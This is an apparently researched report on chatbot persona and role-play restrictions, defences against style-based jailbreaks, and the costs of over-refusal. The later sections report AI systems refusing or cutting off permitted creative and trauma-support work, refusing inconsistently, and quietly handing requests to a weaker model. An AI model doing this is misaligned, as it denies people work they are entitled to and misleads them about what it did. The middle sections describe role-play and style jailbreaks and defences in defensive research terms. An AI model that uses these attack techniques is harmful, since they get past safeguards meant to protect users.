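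The ban also did not end the company's legal problems. In early 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing deal with it, agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, but Kentucky sued in January and Pennsylvania in May. Pennsylvania's complaint concerned a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. A persona like that can also mislead adults, whom the ban on under-18s does not protect.

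Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company faced lawsuits before and after the ban, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that losing its teenage users ruined it. The company planned to keep the service running while it looked for a buyer, and to close the service if nobody wanted to continue it, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026).

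### Meta and OpenAI

Meta's AI characters caused a scandal in the summer of 2025, when an internal document showed that the company's guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors. Meta first barred its chatbots from discussing sensitive topics with teenagers. In January 2026, it announced that teenagers everywhere would lose access to the characters within weeks, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*.

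Meta presented its removal of personas for teenagers as a pause until it had a revised version, with new tools that let parents see and control how their children use AI. The pause covered anyone who gave a teenage birth date, and anyone who claimed to be an adult but whom Meta's age-recognition technology flagged as a minor. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant, with protections for their age.

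*Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to major changes to protect children on its platforms. But its Muse chatbot can take part in sexual role-play with adults. As the adult version allows more, protecting minors depends more on the age check.

OpenAI has kept ChatGPT open to teenagers but restricted certain kinds of role-play. The rules it announced in December 2025 cover sexual, violent and immersive romantic role-play, even when it isn't graphic. ChatGPT should therefore refuse a teenager who asks it to act as a boyfriend, however innocent the scene is. The model still has to recognize the request, but it doesn't have to judge whether this particular romance is harmful.

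OpenAI also has to know which users are teenagers. In September 2025 it said it was building a system to estimate age from how people use ChatGPT, and would treat users as under 18 when it was unsure of their age. A stricter teen mode began rolling out on 18 August 2026, and Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI would try to enrol all young users automatically.

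Treating doubtful cases as minors protects more teenagers but also restricts more adults. Suppose 10% of a service's users are under 18, and its age check correctly identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Out of 100,000 users, the check would restrict 9,000 minors and 4,500 adults, and miss 1,000 minors. The wrongly restricted adults can usually regain access by proving their age, but they have to give the company or its contractor more personal information to do so.

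### Replika and attached users

Replika, a companion app made by Luka, is an example of a developer removing a feature after users had become attached to a character. Many users treated their companion as a romantic partner, and paying users could have erotic role-play with it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. That same month, companions around the world began to reject sexual messages.

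Luka's companions kept their names and appearance, but many users reacted as if a partner had changed or died, and moderators of the app's largest Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka restored erotic role-play only for people who had joined before 1 February 2023.

In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues found that many users felt their companion had become someone else after the update. Those who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn the old companion and to value the new one less. In further experiments, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

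A regulator could reasonably see such attachment as the dependence that makes a product dangerous, especially for someone young or isolated. But attachment also makes sudden removal more harmful, and the people most at risk from the feature may suffer most when it goes. Luka avoided this harm by keeping the feature for those who already relied on it and closing it to others. That compromise would be harder to defend for children, since those already attached are the ones a developer is most worried about.

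### China's rules on humanlike chatbots

In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced much larger removals. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both let users create "agents", meaning chatbots with a fixed name, personality and tone. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported on 5 July that Doubao would take its agents offline on 15 July. Qwen would disable its humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*, from The Decoder, reports that Tencent's Yuanbao made a similar change in June and that more than 300 million people use Doubao each month. Both reports came out before the July shutdown dates, so they don't show whether ByteDance and Alibaba removed the agents on schedule.

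New Chinese rules also took effect on the 15th. They cover services that simulate a human personality and communication style to provide "sustained emotional interaction", and they cite risks such as extremist ideas, privacy leaks, harm to health and addiction. Providers must warn users against excessive use, intervene when someone seems addicted and verify the identity of minors. They also must not foster dependence that crowds out real relationships.

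As reported, these requirements don't ban custom characters. The rules also exempt customer service, workplace assistants and educational tools that don't involve sustained emotional interaction. Doubao and Qwen users had been able to make assistants and tutors as well as companions, so the announced removals went beyond the rules. Withdrawing the whole feature was presumably easier than working out which of millions of characters needed new safeguards.

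The companies may have had commercial reasons too. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments". One industry observer quoted in Global Times' *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* said the platforms might also want to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. Global Times is a state newspaper, but it reported some dissent, including from users of the social network Weibo who objected to losing long-term companions.

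Doubao planned to let those users view and export their agents' settings and conversations until 15 October, when it would delete the data. Qwen's notice, however, said that users would lose access to both after the shutdown. A writer could use an export to keep a story, and a user could try to rebuild a character in another chatbot, though the export wouldn't bring the companion back.

### Did harm fall?

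Little of this evidence is about whether the restrictions reduced harm. Microsoft published no results for its cap. The research on Character.AI describes teenagers' posts from before the ban, and the research on Replika measures what users lost, not whether anyone became safer. In the reports of their announcements, Meta and the Chinese companies gave reasons for their removals but no measured benefit. Any of these companies may have unreleased figures.

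Teenagers who lose access to character chats can't be harmed by them, but the total effect of a removal depends on what they do instead. Some will give a false age or move to a service with weaker safeguards, while others will spend the time with friends or sleeping. A company sees only what happens on its own service, so it can't fully measure this effect.

Developers can reasonably reply that waiting for proof is also risky. The worst outcomes are rare, so proof can take years. Suppose that ten users a year come to serious harm through a service and that a ban would halve the number. Even if the ban did nothing, the count would fall by five or more from one year to the next about 16% of the time by chance. A fall from ten to five would be weak evidence that the ban had worked, and a company that waited for several years of data would leave more people exposed in the meantime. It also couldn't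 ethically run a trial that kept some children in conversations it believed to be dangerous.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, writing for a Washington technology policy think tank, argues that age verification and blanket bans failed on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Character.AI's experience complicates this view, because the company tried parental controls and filters first and still decided that they weren't enough. That doesn't show that better safeguards would fail too, but it makes it harder to ask a company to keep a dangerous feature available while it improves them.

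The developers' reply is strongest when a removal is easy to reverse. Microsoft lost little by acting before it had evidence, since it could raise the cap a few days later and users could start a new session in the meantime. But a companion's deleted history cannot be restored, even if later evidence shows that deleting it didn't help. A developer unsure whether a removal will help could therefore disable the feature and keep the data until it knows more.

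The reply justifies acting before the evidence is in, but it doesn't justify failing to collect evidence afterwards. A company can count events more common than deaths, such as sexual messages to minors, conversations about self-harm that end without any mention of help, and banned users who return with a new birth date. Character.AI had planned to reduce its two-hour limit in steps. If it had made the reductions a week or two earlier for some teenagers than for others, it could have compared the groups and still ended open-ended chats for everyone by its own deadline.

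## Keeping the requested voice while blocking the content

A developer that only wants to stop evasion can keep personas and long conversations, let users choose a voice, and make prohibited content harder to get in any voice they choose.

Researchers have tried four ways to keep the requested voice while blocking the content: training the model to refuse in more styles, rewriting the user's message before the model reads it, having a separate model check the content, and adjusting the model's internal state while it answers. These methods aren't designed for cases where the voice itself is the problem, such as an imitation of a living author or a teenager's attachment to a companion chatbot.

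### Safety training in many styles

Xiao and colleagues propose a defence called SafeStyle to counter the weakness that training on one style creates. The developer adds a few refusals in that style to the training data, so that the model doesn't learn to answer every time the style is used.

Suppose a company wants to train a model on 10,000 requests for poems, each with a good answer. It takes 50 harmful requests already paired with refusals, rewords them to ask for poems, and mixes these examples into the training data. The resulting model should write better poems and still refuse the harmful requests. If the company's data contains many styles, another model finds common style phrases and adds some of them to the 50 examples.

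Xiao and colleagues chose 50 safety examples after trying different amounts with Llama 3.1 8B. More examples lowered attack success further, but the model improved less at the style. They also compared safety examples in different styles. For a model trained on lists, examples in their original mixture of styles also reduced attack success. For a model trained on poems, only examples that asked for poems kept it as safe as before.

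Shakespearean English was one of the harder tests. The table shows how much attack success and style quality changed, in percentage points, after each model's extra training. The style score is the share of harmless requests on which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to its own, corrected for length.

| Model and measure | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
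| Qwen2.5-3B, attack success | −6.0 | −13.7 | −50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, style score | +12.2 | +6.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attack success | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, style score | +2.1 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, attack success | +16.0 | +11.2 | −10.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, style score | +2.2 | +3.4 | +3.0 |

Attack success fell so much for Qwen and Llama partly because both models started out vulnerable to attacks in this style. In a separate test of 36 models, asking for Shakespearean English raised attack success by 28.7 points on average, more than twice as much as any of the other five styles. In the other styles, SafeStyle reduced attack success by 0.6 to 14.1 points from its original level.

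Qwen's style score rose only about half as much with SafeStyle as without any safety examples. Ordinary safety examples reduced the gain by about the same amount, so the loss seems to come from adding refusals at all, whatever their style. Llama and Gemma did slightly better with SafeStyle than without safety examples. Across all 18 combinations of six styles and three models, style scores were higher with SafeStyle than without safety examples in nine and lower in nine, with an average loss of about half a point.

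One rival defence was a safety instruction added to the system prompt after training. In Llama and Gemma models trained on legal documents, the instruction left attack success about 31 points above its original level, whereas SafeStyle brought it below that level. The instruction also made Gemma's Shakespearean English 8.2 points worse than it had been before training, so an added instruction can damage a style more than retraining does.

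A developer can't write safety examples in every style users might request, so the protection needs to carry over to new styles. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on news stories or legal documents and measured attack success on harmful requests in six styles. On average, SafeStyle gave better protection than any of the alternatives. But the average includes the style the model was trained on, so it probably overstates the protection in unfamiliar styles.

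Matching the style matters less when the training data is already varied. On a public set of about 15,000 examples in mixed styles, training without safety examples raised attack success by 30 to 42 points. Adding ordinary safety examples brought it slightly below its original level, and SafeStyle lowered it less than one point further. SafeStyle therefore looks most useful to a company that trains a model for one kind of writing, such as legal drafting, which is also the use Xiao and colleagues have in mind.

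The harmless test requests were ordinary instructions, so the style score doesn't show whether SafeStyle makes a model more likely to refuse a menacing but permitted monologue. The harmful requests were also fixed in advance, so someone who rewords a request after each refusal might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

### Rewriting the message in neutral language

A developer that can't retrain its model can rewrite users' messages before they reach the model. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) had GPT-4.1 rewrite each message in neutral language and gave the chatbot only the rewritten version. The rewriting is meant to keep the meaning of the request but remove any emotion, flattery or politeness that might make the chatbot more compliant.

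They tested this on 16 models. The harmful requests came from three public collections, and GPT-4.1 had reworded them in various tones. The attack success rate fell for every model on every collection. On one collection, it fell from 63.0% to 14.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 28.0% to 11.5% for GPT-4o mini. The table gives the averages over all 16 models, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

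| Collection | Original request | Reworded in a tone | After neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 5% | 29% | 8% |
| HarmBench | 10% | 36% | 11% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 49% | 6% |

For MultiJail and HarmBench, neutral rewriting brought attack success back to roughly its level for the original requests, as expected if it removed only the tone. For JailbreakHub, attack success fell far below its level for the original requests, probably because those requests contained jailbreak wording, such as a role or a scenario, that the rewriter also removed. Removing this wording helps against jailbreaks, but a novelist who asks for a poisoner's monologue wants the chatbot to keep the role and the scenario.

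The defence may be less effective than these falls suggest. GPT-4.1 reworded the requests, neutralized them and judged the answers, so it was partly undoing its own work, and messages written by people may be harder to neutralize. The average success rate for each tone was also below 14%, so the much higher rates in the middle column seem to count a request as successful if any of 11 tones worked. If the rates after neutral rewriting count fewer attempts per request, the comparison exaggerates the defence's effect.

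All the test requests were harmful, so the results don't show what happens to creative requests. An explicit request for a style should survive rewriting, since asking for a sonnet about rain is plainly different from asking for a paragraph about rain. A rewriter is more likely to lose a style that the user demonstrates without naming it. If the novelist writes the first lines of the monologue and asks for the rest, a neutral version of the request might say only that a poisoner greets his guest and is proud of his work, which would leave the chatbot with no voice to continue.

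Other users would lose more. Someone who pastes in a draft for editing would get suggestions about the rewriter's prose rather than their own. In a long role-play, the chatbot would receive a flat summary of each message the user wrote in character. A chatbot can also learn things it needs to know from a user's tone, such as that they are panicking.

A developer could avoid much of this by keeping both versions. The model would first see the neutral version and, if it didn't refuse, would then see the original and reply to it. This would preserve the user's voice, but the model would have to run twice for every message, in addition to the rewriter. The original wording might also draw out more detail than the neutral version had. Panda and Rai's results apply only to a chatbot that never sees the original, so they don't show how well this arrangement would work.

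### Classifiers that judge the content

A classifier can check a conversation for prohibited content without changing the user's message or the chatbot's training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The system starts from a list of plain-language rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, although it is separate from the document that describes Claude's values. The rules define restricted content, such as how to purify a controlled chemical, and permitted content, such as school chemistry. A language model writes example requests and answers of both kinds, and the developers create more by paraphrasing them, translating them and adding known types of jailbreak. This is similar to SafeStyle, except that the classifier, rather than the chatbot, learns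 to recognize harmful content in many forms.

Two classifiers learn from these examples. One checks the user's message. The other estimates, after each token the chatbot writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the chatbot if the estimate passes a set threshold. A character's voice doesn't affect either classifier unless it hides what the character is explaining.

Sharma and colleagues tested a version of the classifiers for chemical weapons on automatically generated jailbreaks, including types that the classifiers hadn't been trained on. Attack success fell from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations with Claude, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

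Testers, about 183 of them active, had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype for bounties of up to $15,000. Role-play was among the many methods they tried. No submission got the prototype to answer all ten prohibited questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so its resistance doesn't show how well a usable version would withstand the same testers.

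#### A cheaper system

Anthropic's later system keeps the refusal rate low and costs far less to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the older pair of classifiers could miss disguised content, partly because the one that read the answer didn't see the question. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer along with the conversation that led to it. Attackers who disguise content also get less accurate answers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another.

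Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the final system begins with a much simpler check called a linear probe. The probe takes the hidden states that the chatbot has already computed, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It averages this score over recent tokens, so that one alarming word isn't enough to trigger it. This should help with fiction, where a character may mention arsenic without explaining how to use it.

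If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange. The system then decides whether to block it from the combined score

*z* = 0.55 *z*₁ + 0.45 *z*₂,

where *z*₁ is the probe's score and *z*₂ is the classifier's. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe passed only about 5.5% of real traffic to the second classifier.

The table shows the systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. They counted a vulnerability as serious if an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions.

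| System | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement in the table is the lower running cost. If the older pair added about a quarter to the cost of running the chatbot, as the 2025 system did, the final system would add roughly 1%. The fall in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older pair refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

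The gain in protection is also uncertain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the older pair's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. No attack on the final system got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme did this against the two-classifier system, but needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

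#### What this means for fiction

A classifier of this kind could let the novelist keep her poisoner, because his pride and menace aren't on the list of restricted content. A working recipe for a chemical weapon is on the list, even if he recites it in verse. The refusal rate is also encouragingly low, at about 50 in every 100,000 requests.

But the 0.05% is an average over all of Claude's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. The rate is probably higher for thriller writers, as it was for people asking about chemistry in 2025, but the published figures don't separate out fiction. When the classifier wrongly flags a story, it can cut off a scene partway through.

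The classifiers also block only the content on their list. Both of Anthropic's systems cover weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and a developer can specify fairly exactly what to block on that subject. The classifiers would not stop a villain from explaining how to defraud a pensioner. Anthropic could add fraud to the list, but it would then have to decide how much a convincing swindler may explain, and mistakes on such a common subject would affect far more stories.

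### Steering the model away from a persona

Activation steering might reverse the change that role-play makes to a model's hidden states. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tried this on Falcon-Mamba-7B, an open state-space model. State-space models carry earlier text forward in a running summary instead of using attention to look back at individual tokens.

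Researchers sent a model harmful requests inside a persona role-play. They calculated a refusal direction from the model's average states for harmful and harmless requests, and a persona direction from how the role-play text changed its state for a harmful request. A simple detector read each message once. If it judged the message harmful, then throughout the answer the software strengthened the refusal direction, suppressed the persona direction, or did both. Llama Guard, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, judged the results.

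| Change to the model's state | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% |
| Both | 17.5% |

Suppressing the persona alone made almost no difference, because it removed the character without making the model more likely to refuse. Strengthening refusal worked better, but the model often declined in its first sentence, then returned to character and complied. In a closely related test that only strengthened refusal, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer, and at least 28 of those went on to give the prohibited help. Suppressing the persona as well seems to prevent this. Chowdhury and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they broke role-play prompts into their components.

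#### Other models

The combined method worked less reliably on other models. On Mistral-7B, a conventional attention-based model, it reduced attack success for the same kind of role-play from 86.0% to 51.0%. In one test on Mistral, strengthening refusal alone raised attack success from 63.5% to 78.0%. Against a different persona attack on that model, the combined method cut attack success from 97.0% to 5.0% in a single run, although neither change achieved much alone. The combined method failed on two models with other architectures. Bosco and Srinivasan say developers have to calibrate it for each model.

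Some of this inconsistency depends on where in the model the developer measures the persona and refusal directions. If they point the same way, suppressing the persona also cancels part of the push towards refusal. Their overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Under the second attack on Mistral, the cosine was 0.76 in the running total that each layer adds to, but −0.02 in the attention components' output before it was added to that total. With directions from the running total, the combined method left attack success at 100%.

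#### The detector decides who keeps the voice

When the detector fires, the user gets a refusal and loses the character. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged and can play a pirate as well as before. An ordinary user's experience therefore depends far more on the detector than on the steering. In a version of the method that only strengthened refusal, the model refused 86.0% of harmless requests that sound alarming when the software steered every answer. When the detector decided when to steer, it refused 12.0%, the same rate as the unmodified model.

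That result comes from the kind of requests the detector was trained on. On a harder set, the detector wrongly flagged 21% of harmless requests, and refusals rose from 32.5% to 46.3%. Bosco and Srinivasan also tried sending a stock refusal whenever the detector fired. This simpler policy blocked the attacks just as well and refused 47.5% of the harmless requests. In this test, steering gave no more protection than an ordinary filter with the same detector.

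The detector could also learn to flag jailbreak wording rather than harmful content. When the researchers trained it only on plain requests, it flagged 78% of harmless requests placed inside jailbreak wording, and all of them on the models with attention. In practice, this would amount to a ban on role-play. Adding harmless requests in the same wording to the training data fixed this for most of the models. On another model, one well-known jailbreak had the opposite effect and caused the detector to miss every harmful request.

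A more useful form of steering would keep the model in character and make it withhold only the prohibited part of an answer. Bosco and Srinivasan measured attack success, refusals, coherence and general knowledge, but not how well a steered model plays a harmless role. Their experiment is good evidence that a persona and a refusal can be separate inside some models, but it doesn't yet show how to strengthen the refusal while keeping the persona.

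### Choosing between them

The rates in the next table come from different models, attacks and judges, so readers can't use them to rank the four methods. The table does show which drawbacks researchers have measured.

| Method | Attack success | Measured effect on harmless use | Evidence of use in a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeStyle | Down 10.5 to 50.5 points for Shakespearean requests | Style score about half a point lower on average | Research only |
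| Neutral rewriting | From 29–49% to 6–11% on average | None reported | Research only |
| Content classifiers | From 86% to under 5% in the 2025 test | 0.05% of real traffic refused by the 2026 system | Tested on real traffic |
| Persona steering | From 81.5% to 17.5% on one model | No added refusals on familiar requests | Research only |

Of the four methods, only classifiers have results from a commercial product. Anthropic ran its 2026 system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which normally means the system labels real messages without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where a quick classifier looks for topics such as biology and triggers a slower check when it finds one. Microsoft was using classifiers in Bing Chat in 2023. A developer could be using any of the other three methods without having said so.

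SafeStyle and content classifiers complement each other for a developer that wants its chatbot to keep playing villains and writing verse. The classifiers give strong protection on a short list of subjects. On every other subject, the chatbot itself has to refuse harmful requests in whatever voice the user asks for, and SafeStyle's safety training in many styles makes that more likely. Neutral rewriting suits a bank's help desk better than a storytelling app, because few of the bank's customers would miss the style it removes.

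## What users lose, and how to measure it

The same restriction can cause very different losses for a bank's customer and a novelist. Developers publish little about these losses, so most of the detail comes from users who complained in the press or on a company's forum. Their complaints show what kinds of loss occur, but not how common each is, because people who had no trouble seldom post.

### From refusals to lost trust

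In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (July 2026), a fiction writer described Claude Sonnet 5 refusing to work on a story idea in which aliens arrive with lost texts that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude's stated reason was that it would be presenting something that affected a real religion as fact. It still refused after the writer explained that the aliens only claimed to have evidence, and that whether they had forged it would be part of the plot.

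Users can lose more from a refusal when it comes in the middle of a story. In *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes playing a vampire who refused to feed on the living. When he asked some villagers whether they kept the blood of their slaughtered livestock, ChatGPT interrupted the story with a safety reminder. In another thread on the forum, a paying user complained that ChatGPT had begun to refuse almost every scene of a months-long project.

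Sometimes the user gets a weaker substitute. In *Gemini Creative Prompts*, posted on Google's developer forum, Gaspar asked whether it was normal for Gemini to refuse descriptions for horror and action novels because they were too gory. Someone replied that it was, and advised focusing prompts on the character's experience and the emotional impact. That may improve some scenes, but a horror novelist who wants the gore has to write it without Gemini's help.

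Users may not notice when another model answers in place of the one they asked. When the Android Authority writer asked about the biology of an imaginary alien, Claude Fable 5 passed the question to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered a much narrower version of it. The writer noticed the difference, but someone with less experience of the chatbot might have assumed the narrow answer was the best it could do.

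Rewording a refused request takes time and doesn't always work. People often explain who they are and why they are asking, which can make another refusal more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt invoked legal authority. It cites a similar result from cybersecurity, where telling a model that the user had authorization raised refusals. One possible reason is that jailbreaks often include such claims, so safety training may teach a model to distrust them.

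The Android Authority writer later sent the same prompts in a new conversation, and Sonnet 5 wrote the alien story without objecting. The writer saw this inconsistency as the real problem. A novelist who can plan around a fixed rule can't plan around a chatbot that may refuse the next chapter after helping with the last three. The writer had started to appreciate Gemini's consistency, despite finding its answers weaker. During a later weekend of deliberate testing, though, the writer met real resistance in only one of about half a dozen conversations.

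### Products that stop working overnight

When a developer changes a model that other companies build on, any new refusals also affect those companies' customers. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* reported a case from May 2025. Jack Darcy, an Australian software developer, was working on a platform that let survivors of sexual violence record what happened to them and turned their accounts into structured reports for legal use. He said therapists, social workers and government agencies used his apps.

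Google's interface let developers choose how strictly to filter different kinds of content, and Darcy had set it to allow this material. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro refused it anyway. By his account, some people got stuck partway through telling their story in an intake interview. Users of an app for people with post-traumatic stress disorder began seeing messages that their experiences were too explicit. Google confirmed that it knew of the report but didn't explain the change.

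The lack of warning was part of the problem. Developers can usually ask for a dated version of a model, so that a product they have tested keeps behaving the same way. Someone replying to Darcy's forum post, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, complained that Google had quietly redirected requests for one dated preview to a newer model. If so, developers had no chance to test the new model before it reached their users.

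Writers described another abrupt change in 2026, in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini models and building on them. According to *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a long thread on Google's developer forum, the safety filter became much stricter around 11 March and began to erase blocked answers completely. Previously, users could keep whatever the model had written before the block. One user reported that the filter erased a scene of a baby eating ice cream. Another tried five times to get a harmless text past the filter, and each failed attempt used up part of the daily quota.

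Google's replies did little to settle the matter. In one, a representative said he had asked his team to clear up the error messages, and users in the thread answered that they were asking about the filter. Something in AI Studio probably did change, since so many people described the same thing. It is much less certain how many harmless texts the filter blocked. One user estimated that at least 70% of the blocks were mistaken, but nobody had kept systematic records before and after March. Some users also wanted sexual role-play, which Google may have meant to block. Others complained that Gemini had become worse at keeping a plot consistent, which may be unrelated to safety.

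### Who bears the costs

The complaints come mostly from people who write about violence, sex, death or religion. A crime novelist may get a refusal every week, while a writer of gentle comedies may never get one. Professionals lose time and can also lose income. A ghostwriter in the AI Studio thread said the blocks were putting a business at risk.

Game makers have a similar problem, since games are full of villains and fights. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) tested AI models on designing interactive stories, with tasks such as writing dialogue and inventing characters. All the prompts were harmless, but Claude Fable 5 refused four of them, and the image generator GPT Image 2 refused one. A few refusals are a bigger problem for a game that generates its dialogue during play than for a studio using a model to write hundreds of lines, because only the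 studio can work around them.

Role-play also helps people prepare for things they find hard. A user in the thread about ChatGPT's new filters valued role-play for slow, safe exposure to medical topics. Someone rehearsing a conversation with a bullying manager needs the chatbot to play an unpleasant one, because practising with a polite one wouldn't prepare them. A history teacher may want a propagandist's speech that is persuasive enough to be worth analysing in class. The unpleasantness and persuasiveness that make these answers useful also make them look harmful.

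People who write in languages other than English may be worse off. In the AI Studio thread, a user in Iran reported that the filter repeatedly blocked a harmless request in Persian but accepted it in English, and several Russian speakers suspected that the filter was stricter with Russian. These are individual reports, and researchers would have trouble checking them with existing tests, which are mostly in English.

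### How researchers measure false refusals

Models rarely refuse to give a pancake recipe, so researchers measure the false refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

A test called XSTest contains 250 such requests, all written by hand, including one that asks for Harry Potter's criminal history. *OR-Bench* (2024) used an automated process to produce about 80,000 in ten categories. It also quotes a borderline case from OpenAI in which a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A model that reacts to the words "how to kill a python" may refuse. The same paper notes that when developers strengthen a model's safety training to make it refuse more harmful requests, the model can also refuse many more harmless ones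 that look similar.

#### What counts as harmless

*OR-Bench* counts a refusal as false when a safe and plausible answer was possible, whether or not the developer's rules allowed the request. ChatGPT's refusal to write as Stephen King was false by this standard because it could have answered safely, even if OpenAI's unpublished rule calls for the refusal.

An automated process can also produce requests that aren't harmless. If 1% of 80,000 requests were wrongly labelled harmless, a cautious model would lose marks for refusing those 800.

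#### Who judges the answers

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search each answer for stock refusal phrases. *OR-Bench*'s phrase detector works only in English, so *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* added French and German phrases taken from answers that models had written in those languages. A phrase search can miss a refusal that contains no stock phrase, and it can count an answer as a refusal when the model apologized before helping.

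A human or another model can read the whole answer, but needs a rule for classifying partial help. Human judges in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) were told to count an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted, or if it dwells on risks instead of dealing with the request.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used two AI judges from different companies, neither of which made the tested model. The judges could label an answer as complied, partial, refused or a request for clarification. Answering the same question in a different framing counted as compliance, and offering to do a different task counted as refusal. Under these rules, judges could reasonably disagree about ChatGPT's story of small-town dread. They could label it complied if they saw King's kind of story in a different framing,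 partial if they saw a watered-down imitation, or refused if they saw a different task.

To check the AI judges, a human labelled 100 answers, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. The two AI judges gave the same label to 89 of these, and the human agreed with 81 of those labels. In seven of the other eight cases, the AI judges labelled the answer a refusal and the human labelled it compliant. AI judges may therefore slightly overstate how often models refuse.

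### Results for recent models

Jordan ran the test in August 2026 on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. About three-quarters of the prompts came from tests of false refusal. The older tests were nearly saturated because the models now answered almost all the harmless requests in them.

On a harder part of *OR-Bench*, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts before Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models, could answer, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Counting only the model's own refusals would have missed nearly three-quarters of the unanswered prompts. Some of the blocks may have been correct, since these prompts are the closest to real harm.

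These percentages are far higher than what ordinary users experience, because researchers deliberately choose difficult prompts. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's classifiers across all of Claude's traffic.

Jordan also sent refused prompts to the models again, leaving out the plainly harmful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 9 prompts on some attempts but not on others. Opus 5 did so for 30 prompts and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for 144. This inconsistency made the Android Authority writer lose trust in Claude, and a test that sends each prompt only once can't detect it.

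### What the tests miss about roles and styles

None of these tests measures false refusals of role-play and style requests in general. They mostly contain plain questions, so a model could pass all of them and still refuse to write a villain's monologue.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) comes closer, because it tested models with assigned personas on tasks such as judging whether a text was offensive. Small changes in the instructions could matter a great deal. Llama 2 13B refused the offensiveness task 74% of the time when the wording didn't force an answer. The wording made little difference on another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But these are older open models, and labelling a text in character is very different from performing a scene.

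The benchmark by Koenitz and colleagues covers creative work and measures quality as well as refusals. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rates each result on scales that include inspiration and production, and is not told which model produced it. The ratings depend on the choice of judge, as Opus 5 and Fable 5 were more lenient when the researchers tried them instead. Sonnet 5 also refused to rate two of the results, so a strict filter can interfere with the measurement as well as the writing.

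Quality matters because a model can comply with a request and still give a dull or useless answer, which a false-refusal test would count as a success. In *Urgent Feedback*, a member of a role-playing community complained that Gemini's writing had become boring and lost its nuance as Google tightened its safety rules.

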